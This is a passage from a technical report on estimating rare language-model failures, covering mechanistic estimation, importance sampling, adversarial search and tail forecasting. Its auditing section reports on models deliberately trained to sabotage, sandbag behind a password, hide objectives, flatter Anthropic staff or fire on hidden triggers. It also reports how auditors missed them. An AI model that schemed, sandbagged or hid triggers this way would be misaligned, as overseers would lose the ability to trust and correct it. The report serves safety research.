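ARC hopes that every network can be treated like this circuit, as a mixture of structure and leftover randomness. The estimator would derive what follows from the structure and use its remaining time to check the rest. Wu and colleagues say that blind checking should never be better than choosing more deliberately what to check.

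ARC adds that if an estimator still does worse than sampling, its explanation must have been incomplete. This follows from ARC's view, but it makes the principle hard to refute, because anyone can blame a bad estimate on a missing piece of explanation.

### Whether every surprise has a reason

The idea that large deviations have causes is familiar in mathematics. Gowers (2023), in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, argues that when a surprising mathematical statement is true, there is a reason for it. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle, and illustrates it in *A computational no-coincidence principle* with the digits of π. Mathematicians expect each digit to appear 10% of the time, though nobody has proved it. If 11% of the digits were 3s, there ought to be an explanation. Even in the first million digits, an excess that large would be about 33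 standard deviations above the frequency expected by chance.

A reason in this sense need not be a proof. ARC's example is Chebyshev's bias, the tendency of primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 to outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. When ARC wrote about it in 2025, mathematicians understood informally why this happens, but their only proof assumed strong, unproved forms of the Riemann hypothesis. The distinction matters because some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, so if reasons had to be proofs, nobody could expect explanations to be short.

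Christiano extends the idea from mathematics to computation. In *Returning to ARC*, he names two bets behind ARC's plan, and the first is that "all computational phenomena have good explanations". For example, simulated billiard balls might drift towards one side of the table when he expected them to spread evenly, or a search algorithm might solve 99% of random problems when he expected 1%. He argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood enough for their analysis to agree approximately with the experiment.

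Language models are the obvious exception. Nobody can work out from GPT-5.6's weights how often it solves a certain kind of maths problem, although anyone can measure that rate. Christiano is betting that such models differ from other computations only in their size and complexity, and he thinks this is very likely to be true. He is much less confident of his other bet, that the explanations can be found with the resources available.

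The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the puzzles people solved tend to be simple enough to state and study, and unsolved oddities attract less attention. Gowers also limits his principle to sufficiently natural statements, and a claim about the average output of one particular network with a trillion weights is not obviously natural.

Some limit of this kind is essential. There are 1,024 statements that take 10 bits to specify, and if each has a 1% chance of being true by accident, about ten will be true without needing a reason. One way to avoid relying on mathematical taste is to call a coincidence outrageous only if it is far less likely than we would expect given the number of candidate statements. But training complicates the count, because it selects one set of weights from an immense number of possibilities.

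The sceptical note *refuting NCP* predicts that ARC's principle will hold for many "squishy" (roughly, compressible) systems, but for uninteresting reasons, and that it won't hold in general. ARC could accept that if trained networks are squishy in the relevant way, though its formal statement of the principle covers every possible parameter setting. ARC has found that other researchers disagree about the underlying intuition, which is partly why it proposed a precise conjecture about circuits that someone might be able to disprove.

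### From matching sampling to beating it

ARC's safety plan needs an estimator that is far better than random sampling, but the principle guarantees only one that is as good. As the 512-run row of the table shows, even the best method is only modestly more accurate than sampling when the remaining uncertainty is pure randomness and the estimator has time to check a sizeable part of it. The principle covers every network and every budget, including such cases, so it can't guarantee a large improvement.

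Matching random sampling achieves nothing when failures are rare, because an estimator that always returns zero can do it. With 10,000 forward passes and a failure probability of one in 10 million, the standard permits the same error as sampling, which is 32 times the probability itself. A guess of zero is off by only the probability. Wu and colleagues point out that random sampling with N runs is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/N.

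ARC expects mechanistic estimation to outperform sampling on trained networks. The error of sampling depends only on the variance and the number of runs, so sampling can't exploit structure. A mechanistic estimator that matches sampling when there is no structure to use should therefore beat it when there is a lot, as in a trained network. ARC's example of a detector with three independent conditions shows how much computation this can save.

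The argument is plausible, but its conclusion doesn't follow from the principle. The error condition only sets an upper limit, so an estimator that did exactly as well as sampling on every network would satisfy it. Sampling itself meets the time limit and, on average, the error limit. The requirement that G be mechanistic is meant to exclude estimators that only match sampling, so the hoped-for advantage depends on the one condition that ARC can't define. ARC presents the step from the principle to the conclusion as a hope, "loosely speaking", not a theorem.

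Using structure also takes time. The estimator has to work through an explanation that may be as large as the network, and exploiting a relevant fact may take longer than running the network. For an unfinished method for networks with one trained layer, ARC saw reasons to expect it to be faster than sampling in practice, but also reasons to expect it to be slower, because the algorithm would probably be complex.

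Wu and colleagues prove that their estimator beats sampling on sufficiently wide random networks of fixed depth, which shows that deduction can be more efficient than sampling. But these networks are untrained, and the estimator receives no explanation of them. No results so far test whether a description of learned structure would add a further large advantage.

### Whether anyone must check the explanation

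None of these versions requires the estimator to check that π is true. In ARC's conjecture about circuits, by contrast, a verification algorithm examines the advice, and for 99% of random circuits it must reject any advice it is given.

For "train and explain", ARC argues that checking is unnecessary because the conjecture already guarantees accurate estimates on average over training runs. It also argues that some true explanations can't be checked without a lot of compute. Suppose a training algorithm tries a million random settings of θ and keeps the one with the highest average output. Purely because of selection, that average will probably be almost five standard deviations above what the network's structure would suggest. An explaining algorithm with access to the search can record that θ is unusual, but it can't give a short demonstration of this, so the estimator has to use the record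 without verifying it.

ARC accepts the same for the context version, in which π has no history. If an all-knowing adversary chose θ to be as misleading as possible, π may simply include that fact.

Requiring explanations that the estimator can check would make the estimate take far more computation. A search over every possible θ could find a deviation roughly √|θ| times the typical one, where |θ| is the length of the parameters. Reducing the error by that factor takes |θ| times as many forward passes, so ARC's checkable version allows the estimator |θ|/ε² of them instead of 1/ε². For a model with a billion parameters, 10,000 forward passes would become at least 10 trillion, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

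ARC's defence is sound for the conjecture as stated, but a developer would want to know about one model from one training run. A guarantee that holds on average over runs allows occasional bad explanations, and it applies only if the explaining algorithm works as designed. The developer could check the estimator against random sampling on common outcomes, but not on failures too rare to sample, where they would be trusting the explaining algorithm instead of the model.

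## The case for letting model internals guide sampling

Hybrid estimators require less trust in an explanation than mechanistic estimates do. They use a model's internals to guess which inputs are likely to cause failures, run the model on more of those inputs, and then correct the result for the oversampling. A bad guess makes the estimate noisier but, in principle, doesn't bias it. The main tool is importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events that is much older than language models.

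### Sampling where failures are common

Write F(x) for the detector's verdict C(M(x)), and D(x) for the probability that the stated distribution gives to input x. The failure probability is then a sum over all possible inputs:

p = Σ D(x) F(x).

Now choose some other distribution q, called the proposal, and multiply and divide each term by q(x):

p = Σ q(x) × [D(x)/q(x)] × F(x).

The sum hasn't changed, but it is now an average over inputs drawn from q. So a developer can draw N inputs from q, run the model on each, and calculate

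p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), where w(x) = D(x)/q(x).

The weight w corrects for sampling from q instead of D. If q makes an input a million times more common than it is under D, a failure on that input counts for a millionth as much. As long as q can produce every failing input that D can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test is exactly p.

Its accuracy depends on the variance. Each term w(x)F(x) has mean p, and its mean square is Σ q(x) w(x)² F(x), which simplifies to Σ D(x) w(x) F(x). Therefore

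Var(p̂) = (1/N) × [Σ D(x) w(x) F(x) − p²].

The variance is small when every failing input has a small weight, but it can be very large if q leaves some failing inputs rare and so gives them large weights. The best possible proposal is D restricted to the failing inputs. Every draw would then fail with weight exactly p, so a single draw would give p exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing p and all the failures, but designers can try to approximate it. Hilton describes a good proposal as one that makes the rare failures more common while staying representative of them.

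Suppose a model fails exactly when an input contains two particular tokens (words or pieces of words), and each appears independently with probability 10⁻⁴, so the failure probability is 10⁻⁸. Someone who has studied the model's weights identifies the two tokens and writes a proposal that includes each independently with probability one half and leaves the rest of the input alone. On average, a quarter of the draws from this proposal fail, each with importance weight 10⁻⁸ ÷ ¼ = 4 × 10⁻⁸. In 1,000 draws, about 250 fail, so the estimate is about 250 × 4 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻⁸.

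When all the failures have the same weight, the relative error has the same form as for random sampling, but with the share of draws that fail, h, in place of p:

relative error = √((1 − h)/(hN)).

With h = ¼ and N = 1,000, this is about 5%. Random sampling would need some 33 billion runs to do as well.

### A trigger that the proposal leaves rare

The same model might also have a second trigger, a single token that appears with probability 10⁻⁶ and is enough to make the model fail. If nobody has noticed this token, the proposal distribution samples it at its natural rate. The true failure probability is then about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, almost all of it due to the second trigger.

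In 99.9% of tests with 1,000 draws, the second trigger never appears. The developer sees about 250 failures, all from the first trigger, and reports a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ with an error of about 5%. The true rate is about 100 times higher. The developer can't detect this from the data, because the error estimate comes from the same draws that missed the second trigger.

The estimator is still unbiased because rare, large overestimates balance the thousands of underestimates. About one test in 4,000 will include a draw that contains the second trigger and neither of the original tokens. The proposal has made inputs without those tokens four times less common, so this draw has a weight of about 4, and the estimate jumps to about 0.004, nearly 4,000 times too high. Unbiasedness is a property of the average over many tests. When a few huge weights dominate the variance, it gives little assurance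 to a developer who runs the test once.

The example also shows what the no-extrapolation rule is for. About 250 of the 1,000 draws contain neither of the original tokens, so they are effectively ordinary random inputs. If the model behaves well on all 250, the usual calculation puts its failure rate on such inputs below about 1.2%. Reporting 10⁻⁸ assumes that this rate is zero. The developer has learned that the known trigger causes failures at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ and that everything else causes them at a rate below about 1.2%. Importance sampling measured the first rate very efficiently but did not improve the bound on the second.

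A common precaution is to draw a fixed share α of the inputs from D itself. No weight can then exceed 1/α, which prevents the largest overestimates, and the estimate can't do much worse than random sampling with αN runs. This doesn't find the second trigger, since with α = 0.1 only 100 of the 1,000 draws would come from D.

### The experiment that importance sampling won

At ARC, Wu and Hilton ran the first systematic comparison of such methods on language models. They used three small transformers (the type of network behind current language models), with one, two and four layers. Their harmless stand-in for a catastrophe was the model giving one chosen token a higher logit, or raw score, than any other candidate for the next token. Each of the eight input distributions picked the token at every position independently, so the probability of any input could be calculated exactly.

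Each method could run the model 2¹⁶ times, or about 65,000. The target tokens had true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so even the most likely ones had only about an even chance of appearing at least once in that many random samples. The reference values for these probabilities were estimates from the 2³² random runs already described. They are rough for the rarest tokens, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² runs.

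Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. Both used gradients, which show how much a small change in the input would raise the target's logit:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) takes the original distribution and raises the probability of tokens that, according to the gradients, favour the target. It treats each position separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) starts from a random input and keeps changing it, with a preference for changes that raise the target's logit. It borrows its suggested changes from greedy coordinate gradient, a method for attacking language models. Since it judges whole inputs, it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

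The other two were forms of activation extrapolation, which runs the model on ordinary random inputs, records what happens near the output, and fits a distribution to the records:

- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The estimate is the area of the curve where the target comes out on top.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each recorded activation into a part along the direction that favours the target and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder. From n real activations it gets n² artificial ones, so 65,000 runs could yield about four billion combinations. A sorting trick avoids having to check them one by one.

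Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the true value to the estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of zero scores infinity, and the importance samplers sometimes returned zero because they found no failing input. So before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve, ap̂ᶜ + b, fitting a, b and c to the known true probabilities of the other tokens.

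The two importance sampling methods performed best, ITGIS on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. QLD came next, and the bell curve and plain random sampling came last. Hilton presented the result as a win for black-box methods over white-box ones, but called the division "a little bit arbitrary", because gradients also depend on a model's internals. In this report's terms, both importance sampling methods are hybrids, because they used the weights to choose which inputs to sample and then estimated the probability from those samples.

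Activation extrapolation also breaks the strict rule, so this is not a defeat for mechanistic estimation. It observes the model's activations on a sample of inputs and assumes that activations on other inputs follow the same distribution. The bell-curve method makes this assumption explicitly. QLD also assumes that the two parts of an activation are independent, because it chose coordinates in which they were uncorrelated in the sample. ARC's Winer explicitly forbids inferring a general correlation between neurons from a correlation on 100 samples, and the same objection applies to assuming an absence of correlation.

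The assumption can also be false. Suppose one part takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the other part is always its square. The two are uncorrelated, yet the first determines the second. A method that recombined them as if they were independent would assign probability 2/9 to the pair (0, 1), which never occurs. Wu and Hilton found that the independence assumption was QLD's limiting factor. The experiment compared two ways of using samples, and no method in it met the standard that ARC later adopted.

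### Whether the ranking survives a different score

The fitted curve weakens the experiment, because a developer facing a real rare failure would have no true probabilities to fit it to. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reran the comparison on the same three models and eight distributions without this adjustment. It introduced a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

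Without the fitted curve, the importance samplers looked much less reliable. On the rarest targets, they often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. QLD never returned zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

The paper also introduced a hybrid method that applies multilevel splitting to activations near the model's output rather than to text. Multilevel splitting replaces one very unlikely search with a series of easier ones. A probability of 10⁻⁸, for example, equals eight successive chances of one in ten. The method starts with a population of activations and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target token. It discards those below a threshold, copies the rest, and moves the copies around at random without letting them fall below the threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares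 that survive each round.

When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat every older method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer one. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The second kind of score seems more appropriate for catastrophic failures, where a false reassurance is worse than a false alarm. But a method that always overestimates the risk is a poor guide to how worried people should be.

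Splitting adds an assumption about how activations are distributed. Its random moves need a formula for how common each activation is, and the method gets one by fitting a heavy-tailed curve to observed activations. The estimates are unbiased for this fitted distribution, which can differ from the real one the developer cares about. Versions that used a bell curve instead of a heavy-tailed one typically had about five times the loss during tuning, so the choice of tail matters a lot. On one distribution, errors in the fitted tail produced some severe underestimates.

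### Hybrids on full-sized answers

The original experiment covered one token, on artificial inputs whose probabilities can be calculated. Real user traffic has no known probability formula, so nobody can calculate D(x)/q(x) for it. Angell and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the request and letting only the model's answer vary. The model gives the probability of any answer, one token at a time, so the weights are easy to calculate.

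They propose sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the same model. To make it, they run the model on safe and unsafe examples, average its internal activations over each set, and subtract the safe average from the unsafe one. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes, a technique called activation steering, makes harmful answers more likely. They then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the unsafe version's probability.

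A strongly steered model may write harmful answers that the original would almost never give, and miss the harmful answers that the original is more likely to give. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the steered model close to the original. They can blend the two models' probabilities at each token, or let the steered model write only the opening and have the original finish. An automatic search on a tenth of the requests chooses how strongly to steer, how much to blend and when to switch.

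With 1,000 samples per request, most of the estimates agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling. It could estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, while random sampling would have only about a 5% chance of seeing such an event in that many. These results are the best evidence that hybrids are practical, since the models had up to 14 billion parameters and the answers were ordinary text.

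It covers only moderately rare failures, though. Ten thousand samples are too few to confirm an estimate of 10⁻⁷, so for the rarest failures we can rely only on the reasoning behind the method. A precise estimate for one request also may not apply to another, since the same study found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. To predict the risk from unseen requests, the study uses extreme value fits, a form of tail statistics.

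In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a different approach, borrowed from physics, to estimate how often an eight-million-parameter model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. They multiply the probability of each text by e^(−λφ), where φ is a readability score and λ sets how strongly to favour unusual texts. To sample from the result, they cut an existing story at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the change by a rule that makes texts appear in proportion to their adjusted probabilities. Combining samples from several values of λ gives estimates for texts far too rare to find by direct sampling.

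This works because readability comes in degrees, so the sampler can move gradually towards stories that are harder to read. A catastrophe detector that returns only 0 or 1 gives the sampler no guidance until it has found a catastrophe by chance. A developer would need a graded signal that a catastrophe was getting closer, and a model's internals might help provide one.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* measures the failure rate on an interpolated version of the model, adjusted until failure is common, and extrapolates back to the original. Failure rates below 50% lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but according to the post, this pattern is empirical and may not hold elsewhere. The approach takes little compute and works with any pass-or-fail test, including a long conversation. However, it lacks the guarantee that made importance sampling attractive,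 because no reweighting corrects the estimate if the line bends.

### ARC's own example is a hybrid

ARC's example of a detector with three independent one-in-a-million conditions also depends on samples. The internals show how the conditions combine, and about three million samples provide estimates of their probabilities, which multiply to 10⁻¹⁸.

Three million draws is optimistic. With a million draws for each condition, the developer expects to see each one once, and has a 37% chance of missing it. If any of the three never appears, which would happen about three times in four, the estimate of the product is zero. To estimate the product to within 10%, the developer needs about 300 hits on each condition, or 300 million draws if the same draws serve for all three. Direct sampling would need 10²⁰ draws for the same accuracy, which is still about 300 billion times as many.

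Nearly all of that saving comes from one structural fact, and ordinary sampling handles the remaining estimation. A developer who stopped there would already have an estimate that plain testing could not feasibly provide.

The conditions have to be independent in the inputs as well as inside the model. If hostile requests also tend to be dishonest, for example, the product of the probabilities will underestimate how often conditions that respond to hostility and dishonesty occur together. Importance sampling can use the same structural knowledge with less risk, because the knowledge only guides where to sample and the estimate doesn't depend on its being exactly right. If somebody can write inputs that meet each condition, a proposal could include each with probability one half. One draw in eight would then fail, and 1,000 draws would give an error of about 8%. The weights would use the true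 joint probability of the inputs, so the estimate would account for a correlation in D.

### Correcting a calculation with samples

Samples can also check a calculation instead of replacing it. Suppose that a researcher has a simplified version of the model, G(x), whose average μ_G can be worked out exactly from the weights. G is then called a control variate. The researcher runs both on N random inputs and uses the samples to estimate only the difference between them:

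estimate = (1/N) Σ [F(xᵢ) − β(G(xᵢ) − μ_G)].

For any fixed β, the correction averages to zero, so the estimate is unbiased however crude G is. Its variance is [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)]/N. This is smallest at β = Cov(F, G)/Var(G), where it becomes

Var(F) × (1 − ρ²)/N,

with ρ the correlation between F and G. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, which is worth about five times as many samples. At 0.99 the gain is about fiftyfold, and at 0.5 it is only a third.

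This approach is attractive because researchers can calculate what they understand and use samples to estimate the rest. Methods that combine calculation and sampling later competed with purely mechanistic ones in the White-Box Estimation Challenge.

For very rare failures, control variates are less useful than the formula suggests. Suppose that p is 10⁻⁸ and that G correctly predicts 99% of the failures, with no false alarms. Then ρ² is 0.99 and the variance falls a hundredfold, but with 1,000 random samples this only reduces the relative error from about 316 to about 32. Almost every set of 1,000 runs would contain no actual or predicted failures, so the estimate would simply equal the calculated average of G. That estimate might be very accurate, but the samples would have contributed nothing to it and couldn't reveal a second trigger that G had missed. To help with rare failures, the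 method has to draw samples where F and G are likely to disagree, which again requires a good proposal.

### What the strict camp replies

ARC's researchers know how well importance sampling did, but they object that it can't reach some failures. Hilton warns against a proposal distribution that concentrates on a tiny part of the failing inputs, as in the example with two triggers. Deceptive alignment would make that likely, because the trigger would be something the developers hadn't thought of or couldn't imitate.

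Wu and Hilton give a sharper example, a hash trigger like the one in Hilton's talk. Suppose a model fails when the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 40 zero bits. Gradients don't help find such an input, because one that nearly works looks no different from any other, and finding one that works takes about a trillion attempts. But anyone who understood the condition could treat the 40 bits as coin flips and immediately estimate the probability of failure as 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹².

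Hilton hopes that an estimator could do something similar inside a neural network. It might find three neurons that each detect a different sign that the year is 2032, and work out from the later weights that the model behaves badly when all three are active. It could then count this as a possible failure without anyone producing an input that activates even one of them. A sampler can't do this, because it has to run the model on an input. ARC wants to go further and cover distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from. Its example is a model that behaves catastrophically when given the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that no one has publicly factored.

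Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate would correct only the failures that were sampled, as with random sampling. In the example with two triggers, the estimate could fall from 10⁻⁸ to zero while the real failure rate dropped by only 1%.

The strict camp can also point to its success on wide random networks. The estimates in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network) beat sampling without running the network, so an estimator doesn't always have to observe behaviour to be accurate.

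Supporters of hybrids can accept the hash example and still question where the explanation would come from. In the example with two triggers, a mechanistic estimate based only on the first would be 10⁻⁸, which is wrong by the same factor of 100. ARC answers that a complete explanation would include the second trigger. That is true by definition, but nobody can yet produce a complete explanation of a trained language model. Until someone can, neither method can account for what researchers have failed to find, but the hybrid at least runs the model, which might reveal a failure they didn't expect.

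Researchers who use samples can still use deduction. Any structure that a mechanistic method discovers can also shape a proposal or serve as a control variate. If researchers learned to read a hash condition from the weights, a hybrid could include the deduced probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ as a separate term and keep sampling for everything else. ARC's Winer already allows researchers to choose at random which parts of a system to examine, so the disagreement is only over what they may conclude about the rest. Researchers using a hybrid can address most of that concern by reporting both an estimate for the triggers that the proposal covers and the much weaker limit that ordinary random sampling gives for all other inputs. Hilton himself thinks that black-box methods could be useful even if they fail in the worst case.

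## The case for better adversarial search and tail statistics

If black-box methods can be useful without a worst-case guarantee, as Hilton thinks, improving them may do more good than waiting for something better. Developers already search for inputs that make a model misbehave and count failures in tests. Both methods work on the largest current models, including those that outsiders can use only through a paid interface, and developers can try to fix each failure they find before release. Nobody can yet calculate a mechanistic estimate for a trained language model. If dangerous systems are only a few years away, a method that catches many failures now could prevent more harm than one that might catch nearly all of them much later.

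### What one failing input is worth

Adversarial training is a contest between two players. An attacker chooses inputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights in response. Write ℓ(M, x) for how badly the model M behaves on input x, and S for the set of inputs the attacker may use. The contest is then

min over M of [max over x in S of ℓ(M, x)].

The attacker searches S for the input with the highest ℓ, and the training algorithm searches for the weights that make that highest value as low as possible. Ordinary training minimises the average of ℓ, which hardly changes if the model fails on one input in 10 million. In the two-player version, that one failure determines the objective if it has the highest ℓ in S.

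Nobody can solve either half exactly for a large model. In practice, a red team of people or other AI models finds some failing inputs, the developer trains the model until it behaves well on them, and the red team tries again. They stop when the red team finds nothing more. That may mean no failures are left, or that the red team isn't good enough to find them.

Suppose a model fails on one ordinary input in 10 million. A test on 10,000 random inputs would almost certainly miss the failure, but a red team whose attempts succeed one time in 1,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one failing input in 3,000 attempts. One such input proves that the failure exists, even if the model has passed every other test. The developer can also rerun the input, study the model's internals while it fails, write variations on the input and train on them all, which an average failure rate alone doesn't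 make possible.

Search does not measure how probable a failure is. The red team's one in 1,000 depends as much on the team's skill as on the model's safety, and is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will meet the failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that optimising for a failure can turn up examples too rare to matter in practice. Search can also miss failures if it covers the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before it reaches the worst failure.

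### Looking for planted aims

Researchers can't easily tell how good a search is without knowing what there was to find, so they plant faults in models and see whether an auditor can discover them.

Adversarial search is easiest when the searcher is told what to look for. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train one model to write inputs that make another behave in a specified way. The target was either an exact string of text or a behaviour described in ordinary language, and the success rate was above 80% for both.

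An auditor usually doesn't know which behaviour to look for. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that Anthropic developed for its assessment of Claude 4. The agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and it uncovered seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Anthropic later tried its pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

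Concealment makes a large difference. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training some models on demonstrations of it and others on documents describing it, then used two kinds of training to stop the models confessing. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses per attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

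The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the target's internals helped on some of the easier models but never matched the best black-box tools. The hardest models had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confession. On these, success averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a real auditor with one right suspicion and nine wrong ones would still have to work out which to act on.

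In one case especially relevant to hidden triggers, some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation, and none of the internal tools helped. The useful clue came from a tool that generated varied sample text from the model, some of which mentioned Anthropic staff. With that tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. So a search can find a trigger that nobody specified in advance, at least when the model's output contains traces of it.

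The clearest failure comes from a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the input contained a password, and three were benign but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They had missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three benign ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right.

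In the same study, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The training also improved some benign models, which made it unreliable as a detector. But developers who mainly want to remove sandbagging don't need to know which models were doing it if the same brief training works on all of them. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may respond to this training more easily than one that underperforms because of its own goals.

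Such results depend on how the faults arose. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective, but they note that behaviours added by narrow training can leave readable traces inside a model. An aim that developed gradually over a whole training run might leave fewer traces.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Tail statistics recover some of the information about frequency that search loses. Jones and colleagues start with the elicitation probability of a query, the chance that one randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A query that draws a refusal 999 times in 1,000 and a harmful answer once has an elicitation probability of 0.001. Unlike a single answer, which is either harmful or harmless, this probability shows how close a query came to producing harm, even if every answer in the test was harmless.

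Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Q(n) is a reasonable forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries. A test of 1,000 queries can roughly measure Q(1,000) but not Q(100,000).

To get there, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution comes to resemble one of three standard shapes. They assume the one called Gumbel, whose tail falls off exponentially, and convert each elicitation probability p into a score

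ψ = −log(−log p),

which spreads the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. In a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is a straight line in ψ. Since one query in n scores above the level they want to forecast,

log(1/n) = aψ + b.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, solves for ψ at a much larger n, and converts it back to a probability.

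The straight line has a simple meaning. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line gives a worst elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the line then continues like this:

| Number of queries | Exponent k, where p = 10⁻ᵏ | Forecast for the worst query |
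|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and tested four Anthropic models, mostly by calculating the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. From the results of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also made the more dangerous mistake,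 underestimating the risk, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail fit.

Errors were smaller in a more realistic experiment, which sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. The average error there was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the queries were 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job). The average error in the worst probability was 0.05, or 0.14 when no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not.

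The forecasts can also guide a search. With a fixed budget, a red team might choose between a cheap model that writes many queries and an expensive one that writes fewer, better ones. Using the forecasts identified the more productive model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

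Angell and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the risk that at least one of n future queries exceeds some danger level τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries at or below that level, the risk is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. With F(τ) = 99.9% and 1,000 queries, the risk is about 63%. They estimated F from 30% of 7,725 queries, and the resulting risk estimates closely matched the risk on the other 70%. This is useful evidence that estimates carry over to unseen queries, but the unseen group was only a little over twice the size of the group used for estimation.

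Real use requires extrapolating much further. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, and they assumed that test and live queries came from the same distribution. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion live ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, and probably to a different mix of users.

### How far to trust a fitted tail

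A small error in the shape of the tail matters more the further the curve extends. A common formula for the chance that a score exceeds a high threshold by more than y, given that it exceeds the threshold at all, is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). An excess of ten times σ then has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. At ξ = 0.1 it is 1 in 1,024, and at ξ = −0.1 it is impossible.

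*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily an estimate of the tail index ξ can go wrong. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise ξ for its toxicity scores by 0.28. Only 100 scores lay above the threshold, but the fit still passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold in each group.

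By that standard, ten scores seem very few. Jones and colleagues need less data because they assume the Gumbel shape and estimate only the slope and position of a line. Their forecasts therefore depend on that assumption being right, and ten scores are too few to test it well.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that if safety training lowers every risk score by the same factor, the tail keeps its shape and a forecast may still underestimate the worst case. The paper proposes training models so that forecasts of their worst behaviour become more accurate. This would help with honest forecasting errors, but it would also select models for how well their observed scores fit a curve.

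### Reaching a rare event in stages

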